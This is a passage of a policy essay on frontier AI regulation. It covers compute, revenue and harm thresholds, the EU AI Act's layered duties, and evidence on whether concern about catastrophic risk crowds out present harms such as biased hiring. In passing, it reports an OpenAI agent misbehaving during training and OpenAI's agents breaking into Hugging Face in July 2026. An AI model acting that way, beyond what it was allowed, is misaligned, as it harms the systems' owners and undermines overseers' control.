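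Definitions are a harder problem. The human rights committee notes that AI now ranges from email spam filters to powerful tools for scientific discovery, and a company can learn very little about its duties from a definition wide enough to cover both. Legislators usually respond by sorting systems into levels of risk. But they then have to place a tool that might unfairly reject thousands of applicants on the same scale as a model that might help design a pathogen, and the two need different tests and different experts. A bill that provides for both may end up containing two sets of rules.

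South Korea shows how this can confuse people. Startups there complained to Ynetnews about vague language. The Stimson Center's guide describes the threshold for high-performance AI as a computer's speed, 10²⁶ operations per second, whereas Cooley describes it as the total number of operations used in training. No existing computer comes near that speed, so on the guide's reading the safety duties would apply to nobody.

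Expertise is a similar problem for a single regulator. Ludlam and colleagues fear that one body covering all sectors would lack specialist knowledge and apply the same approach to hospitals and law firms. Kasirzadeh's network of sector bodies mostly avoids this problem but gives up the single point of responsibility that the British committee wanted.

### What happened to Executive Order 14110

The last objection is that repealing a single framework removes everything in it. Executive Order 14110, which US President Joe Biden signed in October 2023, offers a partial test because it covered both frontier models and current AI systems. It required companies training "dual-use foundation models", meaning general models that could seriously threaten security or public health, to tell the government about their training runs, their protection against theft and their safety test results. Until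 officials set a different threshold, this duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order also directed the Justice Department to coordinate civil rights enforcement against discriminatory algorithms, and called for guidance on AI in hiring by federal contractors and in tenant screening.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty for developers and the instructions on discrimination lost force at the same time, as predicted in the objection.

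Two separate orders would probably have been revoked too. Trump revoked nearly 80 presidential actions that day, including Biden orders that dealt only with racial equity. A president can revoke an executive order alone, but repealing a federal statute takes a vote in both houses of Congress. Acting without Congress, which had passed no general AI law, let Biden issue the order quickly but also made it easy to undo. Narrow statutes can be undone as well, and Colorado has replaced its 2024 law on automated decisions.

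The parts that survived had some other support. Discrimination in hiring and housing stayed illegal because Congress had banned it decades earlier. Biden's budget office had also issued rules for federal agencies' own use of AI, as separate legislation required. The Trump administration replaced those rules in April 2025 but kept the requirements for pre-deployment testing and impact assessments for high-impact uses. The duty on frontier developers rested on Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, rather than on an AI statute, and it ended when Trump stopped using the law for that purpose.

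## Where the line is drawn: compute, company size and severity of harm

A legislature that wants separate rules for frontier AI has to decide whom they bind, usually by training compute and company revenue. It also has to decide how severe a harm must be for the rules to cover it. These criteria only approximate danger, so the rules will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

### What a compute threshold measures

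The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Operations used for later fine-tuning and modifications count toward California's total, along with those used for the initial training, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

A common rule of thumb gives a good estimate of training compute:

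training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer multiplies every parameter by a number and adds the result to a total, which makes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards to find how much each parameter contributed to the model's error, which takes about four more. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

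6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This model's training compute is well above the EU line but about a third of California's. It would have crossed the EU line after roughly 4.2 trillion training tokens and California's after about 42 trillion. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that training Llama 3.1-405B, a Meta model of about this size, took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

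Compute is an attractive test because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. Caputo explains that capability used to rise with compute regularly enough for regulators to predict roughly how large an advance a training run would bring. The choice of 10²⁶ as the threshold is much less scientific. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) find nothing in the research literature to suggest that models above it are especially likely to be capable of causing a catastrophe. Most supporters of SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, defended the number as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

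The formula also doesn't specify whether to count, for example, operations used to write training data with another model, restart a failed run, or try a technique that doesn't work. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that leaving out repeated work and discarded branches would let developers hide a substantial part of their development from oversight. But counting everything would require regulators to audit training practices closely, and Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that this would make anyone safer.

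### How many models and companies are covered

Epoch AI's list of public models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations stops around mid-2025. It has 33 models from a dozen developers, including Aramco and Huawei as well as the familiar American companies. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10²⁶, and the estimate for Claude Opus 4 is much less certain.

Outsiders often can't tell whether a model is above a compute threshold, because many developers don't publish how much compute they used in training. Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. It estimates that training GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations, but an error of that size could put the true figure at 1.4 × 10²⁶, above California's threshold.

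Forecasts suggest that both lines will soon cover many more models. The table gives median forecasts from *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025), with 90% ranges in brackets.

| By the end of | Models above 10²⁵ | Models above 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

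Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) similarly forecasts about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one) and more than 200 by 2030. Both forecasts extrapolate from the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. Both also count models that a given law might not cover, such as those available only in China.

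There are fewer companies than models, since one company can train several of these models. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that about five to eight companies fall under the California statute. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the European Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about their safety measures. The Commission didn't name the companies, and a request for information doesn't show that a company has a model above the line.

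### Moving the line

In the median scenario of Epoch AI's forecast, the compute used for the largest training run grows by a factor of 4.6 each year. At that rate, the gap between a fixed compute threshold and the largest run widens tenfold every eighteen months. A law with such a threshold that covered a handful of leading models when it passed would soon cover dozens of ordinary ones.

Regulators could instead tie the threshold to the frontier, for instance by covering every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Kumar and Manning expect this rule to cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, though their range runs from 6 to 35. Regulators could plan their staffing around such a number. But if a model is dangerous in 2026, an equally capable one will still be dangerous in 2028, when the threshold may have risen too high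 to cover it. One company could also raise the threshold for everyone. If it trained a model with 10²⁸ operations, the rules would no longer cover a rival's new model at 9 × 10²⁶, even though that model would be no safer than before.

Most legislators have preferred a fixed threshold that can be revised. The European Commission can change its threshold by a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Nine months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission still hadn't committed to a revision, although tens of models were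 about to pass the threshold.

California leaves it to the legislature to change the definition, and the state's Department of Technology recommends changes each year, according to Goodwin. A federal agency might struggle to revise a vague definition by itself. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that American courts no longer follow Chevron deference, under which they accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

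### Revenue, research spending and regulating the company

California reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 uses the same test, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Revenue is easy to check, and the test spares small companies the paperwork. But a developer's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A start-up can raise and spend billions before it sells anything, and in California it would not have to publish a safety framework even if its model matched OpenAI's best.

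Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest basing the threshold on research spending. Their sample clause covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on developing broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. This would include a start-up that spends that much but has no sales. They also expect a spending threshold to need revising less often than a compute threshold, because the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than the models do.

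Their larger proposal is to regulate the company and not just its models. They compare AI developers to banks, whose safe products can turn risky overnight if the bank's own procedures fail, whereas a drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Some of the risks at an AI developer also have little to do with any one model. For example, a foreign government might steal a powerful training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's security. Two of a developer's models could also pose a risk together that neither poses alone, if one acts skilfully but knows nothing dangerous about pathogens and the other is weaker but has that knowledge.

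Regulating the company would also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. The developer could report regularly on any dangerous capability it had found in anything it was training, storing or deploying. A duty to do so would cover an agent that misbehaves during training, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, without anyone having to calculate the agent's compute.

A company comes under SB 53 if it trains even one model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some of the law's duties then apply to the company's conduct, such as how it protects models from theft. Ball and Ramakrishnan described this kind of mix of model-based and company-based rules two months before the law passed, and considered it a sensible intermediate step.

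Companies might evade a spending test by dividing research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have ways to treat linked companies as one, and that such evasion would be obvious in so small an industry. The harder objection is that dangerous capabilities may become cheap. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that frontier developers would then be only part of the problem, and admit they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier.

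### Measured capability

Regulating models that tests show can do something dangerous, such as plan a cyberattack, would be more direct. For this reason, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) define frontier models by their dangerous capabilities. But if duties begin only with a bad test result, a developer can avoid them by not testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan call such incentives perverse, since the public relies on developers to discover what their models can do. They add that dangerous properties are likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to measure.

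Regulators can avoid much of this problem by applying the two criteria in sequence. Compute or spending would determine which developers have to test their models, and the results would determine what else those developers have to do. The EU's AI Act has a version of this arrangement. Under Article 51, the Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ floating-point operations as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above that threshold.

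Tests have also become more informative since Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote in July 2025, at least for cyberattacks. OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at its "Critical" level, which shows that a developer can act on a capability threshold. But OpenAI set that threshold itself, and a law that adopted such levels would need someone else to set them. The slow discovery of what GPT-3 could do also showed that tests will always miss some abilities.

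### How large a harm has to be

Even a company above the compute and size limits has frontier duties only for sufficiently large harms. California sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident. These numbers are political choices. An earlier draft used more than 100 people instead of 50, according to a California Assembly analysis, and SB 1047 used $500 million in damage. The federal draft uses California's numbers.

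Applied to the three example harms, California's definition excludes two completely.

The hiring tool falls outside even if it unfairly costs 100,000 applicants $15,000 each in lost pay. The total would be $1.5 billion, but it would come from thousands of separate decisions, and lost pay is hard to describe as property damage. The teenager's self-harm falls outside because it injures one person at a time.

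The attack on a hospital's network is also too small if it affects one hospital and injures a few patients. But suppose the attacker got in through a software supplier that served forty hospitals, and two patients at each were seriously injured. Those 80 injuries would pass the threshold if a court treated the attack as one incident. The attack might still not meet California's separate condition that the model acted without meaningful human oversight. The federal draft might be broader. In Broadband Breakfast's summary, it covers a model "conducting cyber attack or taking harmful autonomous action without meaningful human oversight", and it is unclear whether "without meaningful human oversight" also applies to cyberattacks.

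The size of the harm matters less for prevention than this suggests, because the definition covers risks as well as past events. A developer that has to consider an attack on forty hospitals will probably also block the skills needed to attack one. The job applicant gets no comparable benefit, because measures to prevent mass casualties would not make a ranking fairer. Excluding her is reasonable if another law covers her case, but otherwise she has no legal protection.

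### How dangerous models end up below the line

Developers can now improve a model substantially without a larger initial training run. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, learned through trial and error to work through a problem before answering, and it does better on many tasks when it spends longer on this step. That extra computing happens when someone uses the model, so it doesn't count as training compute. A few months later, the much smaller o3-mini matched o1 in mathematics and coding, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's mini models are probably below even the EU's compute threshold. Someone could also run dozens of them in parallel on one task, and no threshold for a single model would account for that.

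More training compute doesn't guarantee a more capable model either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet it didn't do markedly better in assessments than smaller models such as GPT-5. Other companies had spent heavily on experiments to find more efficient methods.

Developers can also stay below a compute threshold through distillation, which means training a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher" so that the student acquires much of the teacher's skill. If training the teacher took 2 × 10²⁶ operations and training the student took 5 × 10²⁴, the student is below both thresholds on its own but above both if regulators add the teacher's compute. The European Commission supports counting the teacher's compute, according to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*.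 This closes the gap, but it would also cover a student that had learned only to summarise meetings. A company that trains its student on the answers of a competitor's model may also not know how much compute was used to train that model.

Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and once they have, its developer can no longer monitor or block them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. Some are large enough to fall under frontier rules, and in Europe an open licence doesn't exempt a developer from the systemic-risk duties, as Arab 48 notes. A lower threshold would cover more open developers, but they still couldn't monitor or block people who had downloaded their models.

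Specialised biological models are the clearest gap. Epoch AI searched for biology models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and found none. California's law would exclude most of them at any threshold, because it covers only models "designed for generality of output", as Goodwin quotes it. Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that small specialised models might be just as dangerous, therefore also applies to the law he signed. Biden's executive order had addressed this by setting a separate, much lower threshold for biological models.

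### Weighing the mistakes

Five invented cases show how the tests differ. The last column is Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample spending test.

| Case | EU: above 10²⁵ | California: above 10²⁶, revenue above $500m | Research spending above $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 400-billion-parameter model above, from a company with $2bn in revenue that spends $1.5bn on research | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
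| Harmless model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations; revenue $700m, research $300m | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Dangerous model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations; no revenue, research $2bn | Covered | Lighter duties only | Covered |
| Dangerous small model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, from one of the largest developers | Not covered unless the Commission designates it | Company covered, but no report on this model | Covered |
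| Model for designing pathogens with 10²⁴ operations, from a laboratory that spends $20m | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

How many harmless models a law should cover to catch one dangerous model depends on what compliance costs. Suppose that making a developer assess a dangerous model cuts the chance of a $10 billion loss by one percentage point, which is worth $100 million. If each assessment costs $1 million, the rule can cover up to 99 harmless models for every dangerous one and still be worthwhile. If compliance costs $20 million per model because the law also requires audits and long testing, the limit is four. The threshold should therefore be higher when the duties are heavier. Europe has a lower threshold than California but firmer duties, so it has more reason to revise its threshold.

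A broad line costs money, and Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that it might also lead regulators with few technical staff to spend their time on the harmless model in the second row and overlook the dangerous one in the fourth. Kumar and Manning suggest either removing less risky models from the rules or keeping them in with lighter duties. Keeping them in is safer while nobody can reliably tell which models are harmless, provided the regulator has enough staff to read the reports.

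Most of these gaps call for better drafting. A threshold that has become too low should be raised. If a leading developer releases a small model with dangerous skills, rules that apply to the company can cover it, because the company is still easy to identify. The case for a separate set of frontier rules holds despite these problems, since a few developers still control the dangerous models.

The case for regulating only the largest AI developers is weaker when others can obtain the same capability. If a laboratory can build a pathogen-design tool for $20 million, no duty on OpenAI will stop it, and a line low enough to include the laboratory would also include much ordinary medical research. Governments would have to rely more on measures such as screening synthetic DNA orders. Open-weight models are an intermediate case because frontier rules can give defenders about four months' warning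 before anyone can download the same capability. That may be enough time to repair known software flaws, but it is far too short to develop and distribute a vaccine.

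## Whether attention to catastrophic risk crowds out present harms

However lawmakers define frontier models, work on rules for them may crowd out rules for current systems by taking attention, money or legislation that present harms would otherwise have received. Critics who say political attention is scarce are often claiming at once that the public stops worrying about present harms, that the press and legislators stop discussing them, and that governments move money and staff away from them. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't establish the others, since voters may worry a great deal about biased hiring while ministers pay nobody to look into it.

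*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into causal steps. Anyone who makes the argument has to show that something changed, that talk of existential risk caused the change, and that present harms received less attention as a result. The second step can fail if the talk and the change share a cause. For example, ChatGPT may have caused both the boom in AI investment and the fear of extinction.

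### What the public worries about

The best evidence on public opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). The study consisted of three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first and third recruited only Americans, and the second split its 3,000 participants equally between the United States and Britain.

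Some participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate risks, such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

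If reading about extinction distracts people from bias and job losses, their ratings of these immediate risks should fall. The table shows how the existential headlines changed those ratings, in points on the scale. The P-values in brackets are adjusted for the number of tests, and researchers usually treat an effect as real only if its P-value is below 0.05.

| Rating of immediate risks | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
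|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1–5 scale | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability, 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, 1–10 scale | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact, 1–10 scale | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3, on the five-point scale. But only one figure in the table is negative, a fall of 0.42 in Study 2. That fall would be expected if the distraction argument were right, because a biased hiring tool may well look less important to someone who has just read about extinction.

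Study 3 was larger and didn't reproduce the fall. Its P-value before adjustment was 0.45, which implies that the true effect on perceived impact is probably between about −0.2 and +0.4. That range includes a small distraction effect but not one as large as Study 2's. However, Study 3 had no British participants, and it asked people to rate every statement, while Study 2 asked for one per category.

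A bigger limitation is that the participants never had to choose. They could rate every risk as serious, whereas a legislature with one free week before recess has to prioritize. They also read a few headlines once, whereas critics worry about years of coverage. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for AI policies and for a petition, which is closer to politics, but their article concentrates on the three ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes states the conclusion more cautiously than their article's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

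Even some former believers in the distraction argument take the experiments seriously. Arvind Narayanan, who favors regulating uses of AI rather than models, said when the article appeared that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He also no longer thought that AI safety advocates were displacing AI ethics advocates in policymaking, a claim the experiments didn't test.

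In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues had 1,063 Americans choose between messages about AI for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025). Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages, drawn from a pool of eighteen, and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. The messages covered six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Jobs scored highest and children also did well. Existential risk came last overall, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

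With only three messages per theme, wording can matter a lot. One odd line about an AI therapist pulled down the mental health average. The researchers work for advocacy and campaign organisations and want the public to press for rules that would reduce catastrophic risk. If anything, that makes their result more believable, since they report that their own side's main message works badly. But the test can only show which message is stronger, not whether hearing about extinction makes people less willing to act for children.

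Public concern about present harms therefore seems fairly robust, at least up to late 2025. Neither study covers the period after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, when the heads of the largest AI companies gave warnings of catastrophe that were much more prominent than five headlines in a survey.

### What the press and legislators discuss

Public opinion can stay the same while the political agenda changes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore argues that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

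News coverage offers little support for the claim that extinction risk came to dominate discussion of AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 16,312 articles from 27 countries that reported negative impacts of AI between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could count in more than one category of impact.

| Type of risk | Share of articles |
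|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance and mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13% of the articles, nearly twice as many as existential risk. These figures are rough. A language model sorted the articles and often disagreed with human coders, and most of the articles the team looked for were behind paywalls or had disappeared. The figures also combine almost three years of articles, so they can't show whether coverage of existential risk grew at the expense of other subjects. Existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% from left-leaning ones. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*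 (2025), a related study of six countries by the same researchers, found that right-leaning American outlets reported most on malicious use, and left-leaning ones on socioeconomic and environmental risks.

*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) follows the Swedish debate over time, using 74 newspaper opinion pieces about AI published up to October 2023. The researchers judged that 31 pieces made an argument about short-term risks, 11 made one about long-term risks, and the rest made no argument about risk. Both kinds of argument became more common after the release of ChatGPT, but short-term pieces increased more. None of the politicians or computer scientists in the sample wrote about long-term risk. The sample is small enough for one writer to affect the counts, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11 long-term pieces.

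Other studies suggest that the coverage became more anxious but not much more specific. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of AI articles with language of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8% after ChatGPT's release. The articles often referred vaguely to "AI risks", which readers could take to mean lost jobs or killer robots. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) reported that three leading American dailies emphasized everyday uses and current impacts more than speculative futures.

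*Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (Grunewald, 2023) is the most direct attempt to test the claim about organisations. The essay examines Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and new policies after existential risk became prominent in spring 2023. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many users work on extreme risks. Grunewald worked in AI governance and disclosed that he was closer to those who worry about existential risk.

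For the searches, he assumed that general interest in AI drives interest in existential risk and in every other topic, and that nothing else affects both. After accounting for general interest, he couldn't distinguish the effect of interest in existential risk from zero for most topics. Extra interest in existential risk went with more searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and fewer for copyright. His table also shows a small fall in searches for "AI ethics", with a 95% interval of −0.24 to −0.02 standard deviations, though his summary names only copyright as a possible exception.

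The method is weak, as Grunewald admits. A Senate hearing on AI might lead people to search for both extinction and copyright, and this would appear in his model as an effect of one on the other. The model also showed interest in existential risk slightly reducing interest in Paul Christiano, a well-known researcher on that subject, but this result is probably noise.

Grunewald's figures on grants are more concrete. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three, almost four times as much per year. Ten American foundations announced in November 2023 that they would give more than $200 million for work on current harms. But his table lists no 2023 renewal of the two-year, $1 million grant that the MacArthur Foundation gave DAIR in 2021, so not every group clearly gained. Foundations also take months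 to decide on grants, so it was too early to see much of an effect. His data rule out a sudden collapse in funding for these groups but not a slow decline.

There is less evidence on legislators. Grunewald noted that three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 related to existential risk, which he counted as some evidence of crowding out. The organisers had said beforehand that other international bodies were better suited to deal with bias and misinformation. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference.

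*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six Senate Judiciary hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses. One hearing was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, while the rest had general titles such as "Principles for Regulation". But titles are weak evidence of what senators asked, and the study looks for assumptions the witnesses shared rather than measuring how long they spent on each risk.

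Researchers don't seem to have abandoned fairness. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), the topic stayed near 40% of AI ethics papers between 2020 and 2025. But that share doesn't show whether AI ethics as a whole shrank relative to safety research. Safety research also moved toward systems in use. Agent foundations, its most theoretical branch, fell from 17.6% of safety papers to 0.6%.

### Money for frontier AI and for existing regulators

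Britain's budgets are a good place to look for crowding out, because the country created a frontier AI body and left most other AI harms to existing regulators. In April 2023 the government announced £100 million in start-up funding for the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute later that year. In February 2024 it announced £10 million to help regulators develop their skills and tools for AI, or about £770,000 each if divided equally among 13 regulators. In May 2024 a House of Commons committee called the £10 million clearly insufficient.

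The ratio of ten to one overstates the difference in effort. The taskforce had to hire from AI companies and pay for computing, while the regulators already had staff, offices and legal powers. A privacy regulator normally pays for an investigation of a hiring tool from its ordinary budget, which the £10 million doesn't include. No official series seems to separate regulators' AI spending from the rest, so nobody can make a proper comparison for later years. The gap probably persisted, since the government said in 2023 that it intended to keep the institute's annual funding at its 2024–25 level until 2030, if the institute could show it still needed the money.

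Even an accurate comparison would show only that ministers preferred to spend on frontier AI. The institute crowded out the regulators only if the regulators would have received more money without it. That is possible, because both sums came through the same department. But ministers may have found £100 million because frontier AI was new and interested the prime minister, and the Treasury might otherwise have kept the money. The public announcements don't describe a larger plan for regulators that the government gave up.

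### What the 2025 renamings did to work on bias

When Britain's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2023, the government said it would examine risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to loss of control over AI. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". This is the clearest case of a public body that stopped focusing on a present harm while continuing its work on catastrophic risk.

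After the change, however, the institute still covered some present harms. It gained a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office on problems such as fraud and AI-generated images of child abuse, both of which already hurt people. The government was choosing security over fairness, rather than future risks over present ones. The science secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the institute's work would not change, which suggests that it had not been doing much on bias anyway and that job applicants mainly lost a promise of such work.

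In June 2025 the American AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to resist burdensome foreign regulation of American companies. In March, *Wired* had reported that new instructions for the institute's research partners already omitted references to "AI safety" and "AI fairness", and asked them to reduce "ideological bias".

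A change of government explains the American case better than crowding out does. President Trump's officials were withdrawing from anti-discrimination work well beyond frontier AI. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law removed its AI guidance from its website in January 2025. In April Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases about policies that have discriminatory effects but no discriminatory intent. None of this freed money for catastrophic risk, and the administration disliked the word "safety", so concern about catastrophic risk can hardly have distracted it from present harms.

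Party politics can't explain the British change in the same way, because Labour had been in office since July 2024. Ministers wanted faster growth and closer relations with Washington. Days before the renaming, Britain joined the United States in declining to sign a declaration on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris. These motives could account for dropping bias even without any concern about extinction. Building the institute around catastrophic risk may also have made bias easy to drop, because few of its staff had joined to work on bias. The official statements don't show which influence mattered more.

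### What would settle each claim

A better experiment on public opinion would expose people to warnings of catastrophe for several months and then ask them to divide a fixed budget between, for example, inspections of hiring tools and tests of frontier models. They should also be able to take money from outside AI. The warnings would count as a distraction if people who had read them moved money to the tests from the inspections, but not if they took it from road building. The same experiment could test for distraction in the other direction by checking whether stories about chatbots and children reduce concern about catastrophe.

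Researchers could track attention in the press and legislatures with weekly counts of articles, hearing time, parliamentary questions and amendments, sorted by type of risk, from before ChatGPT's release to the present. The July 2026 break-in would make a useful test, because its timing had nothing to do with hiring or credit. If attention to those subjects fell in the weeks afterwards, compared with the same weeks in earlier years, that would support the claim of crowding out. A brief fall might not matter much unless a bill on automated decisions lost its place on the timetable.

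Measuring the effect on budgets requires an estimate of what regulators would have spent otherwise. Suppose spending on AI by existing regulators grew by 10% in countries that set up a frontier AI institute and by 25% in similar countries that did not. The gap of 15 percentage points would be a first estimate of crowding out, provided the two groups had previously followed the same trend. The estimate would still be shaky, because there are so few institutes and governments differ in so many other ways. Internal papers could be more revealing than statistics. Strong evidence would include a memo in which a Treasury refused a regulator's request because the money had gone to frontier AI, or records showing that a ministry had moved discrimination specialists to work on pathogens.

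## The European Union: two sets of duties in one law

The European Union's AI Act offers a partial test of whether frontier rules crowd out rules for current systems, because it contains both. In July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for hiring tools and other sensitive systems but kept the original dates for frontier model duties. Critics who think frontier rules displace other rules would predict this, but missing technical standards or industry lobbying could also explain it.

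### Five layers of duties

The Act has five layers of duties, and one product can come under several of them. The first three apply to AI systems and the last two to general-purpose models.

| Layer | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | Nobody may sell or use certain systems, such as most of those that infer workers' emotions | February 2025; December 2026 for two new bans |
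| High-risk systems | Vendors manage risks, check data for bias and document the system; deployers supervise its use | December 2027 for sensitive fields; August 2028 for regulated products |
| Transparency | Companies disclose chatbots and deepfakes, and mark synthetic content | August 2026; December 2026 for marking by systems already on sale |
| All general-purpose models | Developers document the model, publish a summary of its training data and adopt a copyright policy | August 2025 |
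| Models with systemic risk | Developers also test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents | August 2025 |

A system counts as high-risk if its maker intends it for a sensitive field on the Act's list, such as recruitment, credit or education. It also counts if it is a safety part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift. The last layer applies to models above the compute threshold and to any others the Commission designates.

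### One model on its way to a hiring tool

A company that trains a model above the threshold must notify the Commission, and it will probably follow the Code of Practice, a guide to the duties for models. The Code is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes it as the default way to show compliance. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer that signs the Code writes a framework explaining which levels of risk it would accept, runs light tests at set points in the model's life, and carries out a full risk assessment before release.

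A vendor then uses the model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, which makes the vendor the provider of a high-risk system. From December 2027 the vendor will have to manage the tool's risks, examine its data for bias and make sure that a person can oversee it. The vendor will mostly check its own compliance, since the Act doesn't require an outside body to certify recruitment tools.

The employer that buys the tool is the deployer. It has to follow the vendor's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, and tell applicants that it uses the tool. A private employer usually doesn't have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights, because that duty covers only public bodies and a few kinds of private service.

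These roles change if an employer uses a general chatbot to rank applicants. The employer has then turned the chatbot into a high-risk system and takes on the vendor's duties. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the chatbot's maker must help the employer comply, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A developer that sells its own recruitment tool has both sets of duties.

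A bias that comes from the model itself is a harder case. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights organisation, argues that the vendor's duties may not cover it. The vendor has to deal only with risks that it can reasonably reduce through the design of its own tool or by providing technical information, and redesigning the tool won't retrain the underlying model. This gap is real but perhaps narrower than CDT suggests, because a vendor that finds its tool marking down mothers can add checks or buy a different model. Whether the developer also has to look for such a bias depends on what counts as a systemic risk.

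### The dispute over four compulsory risks

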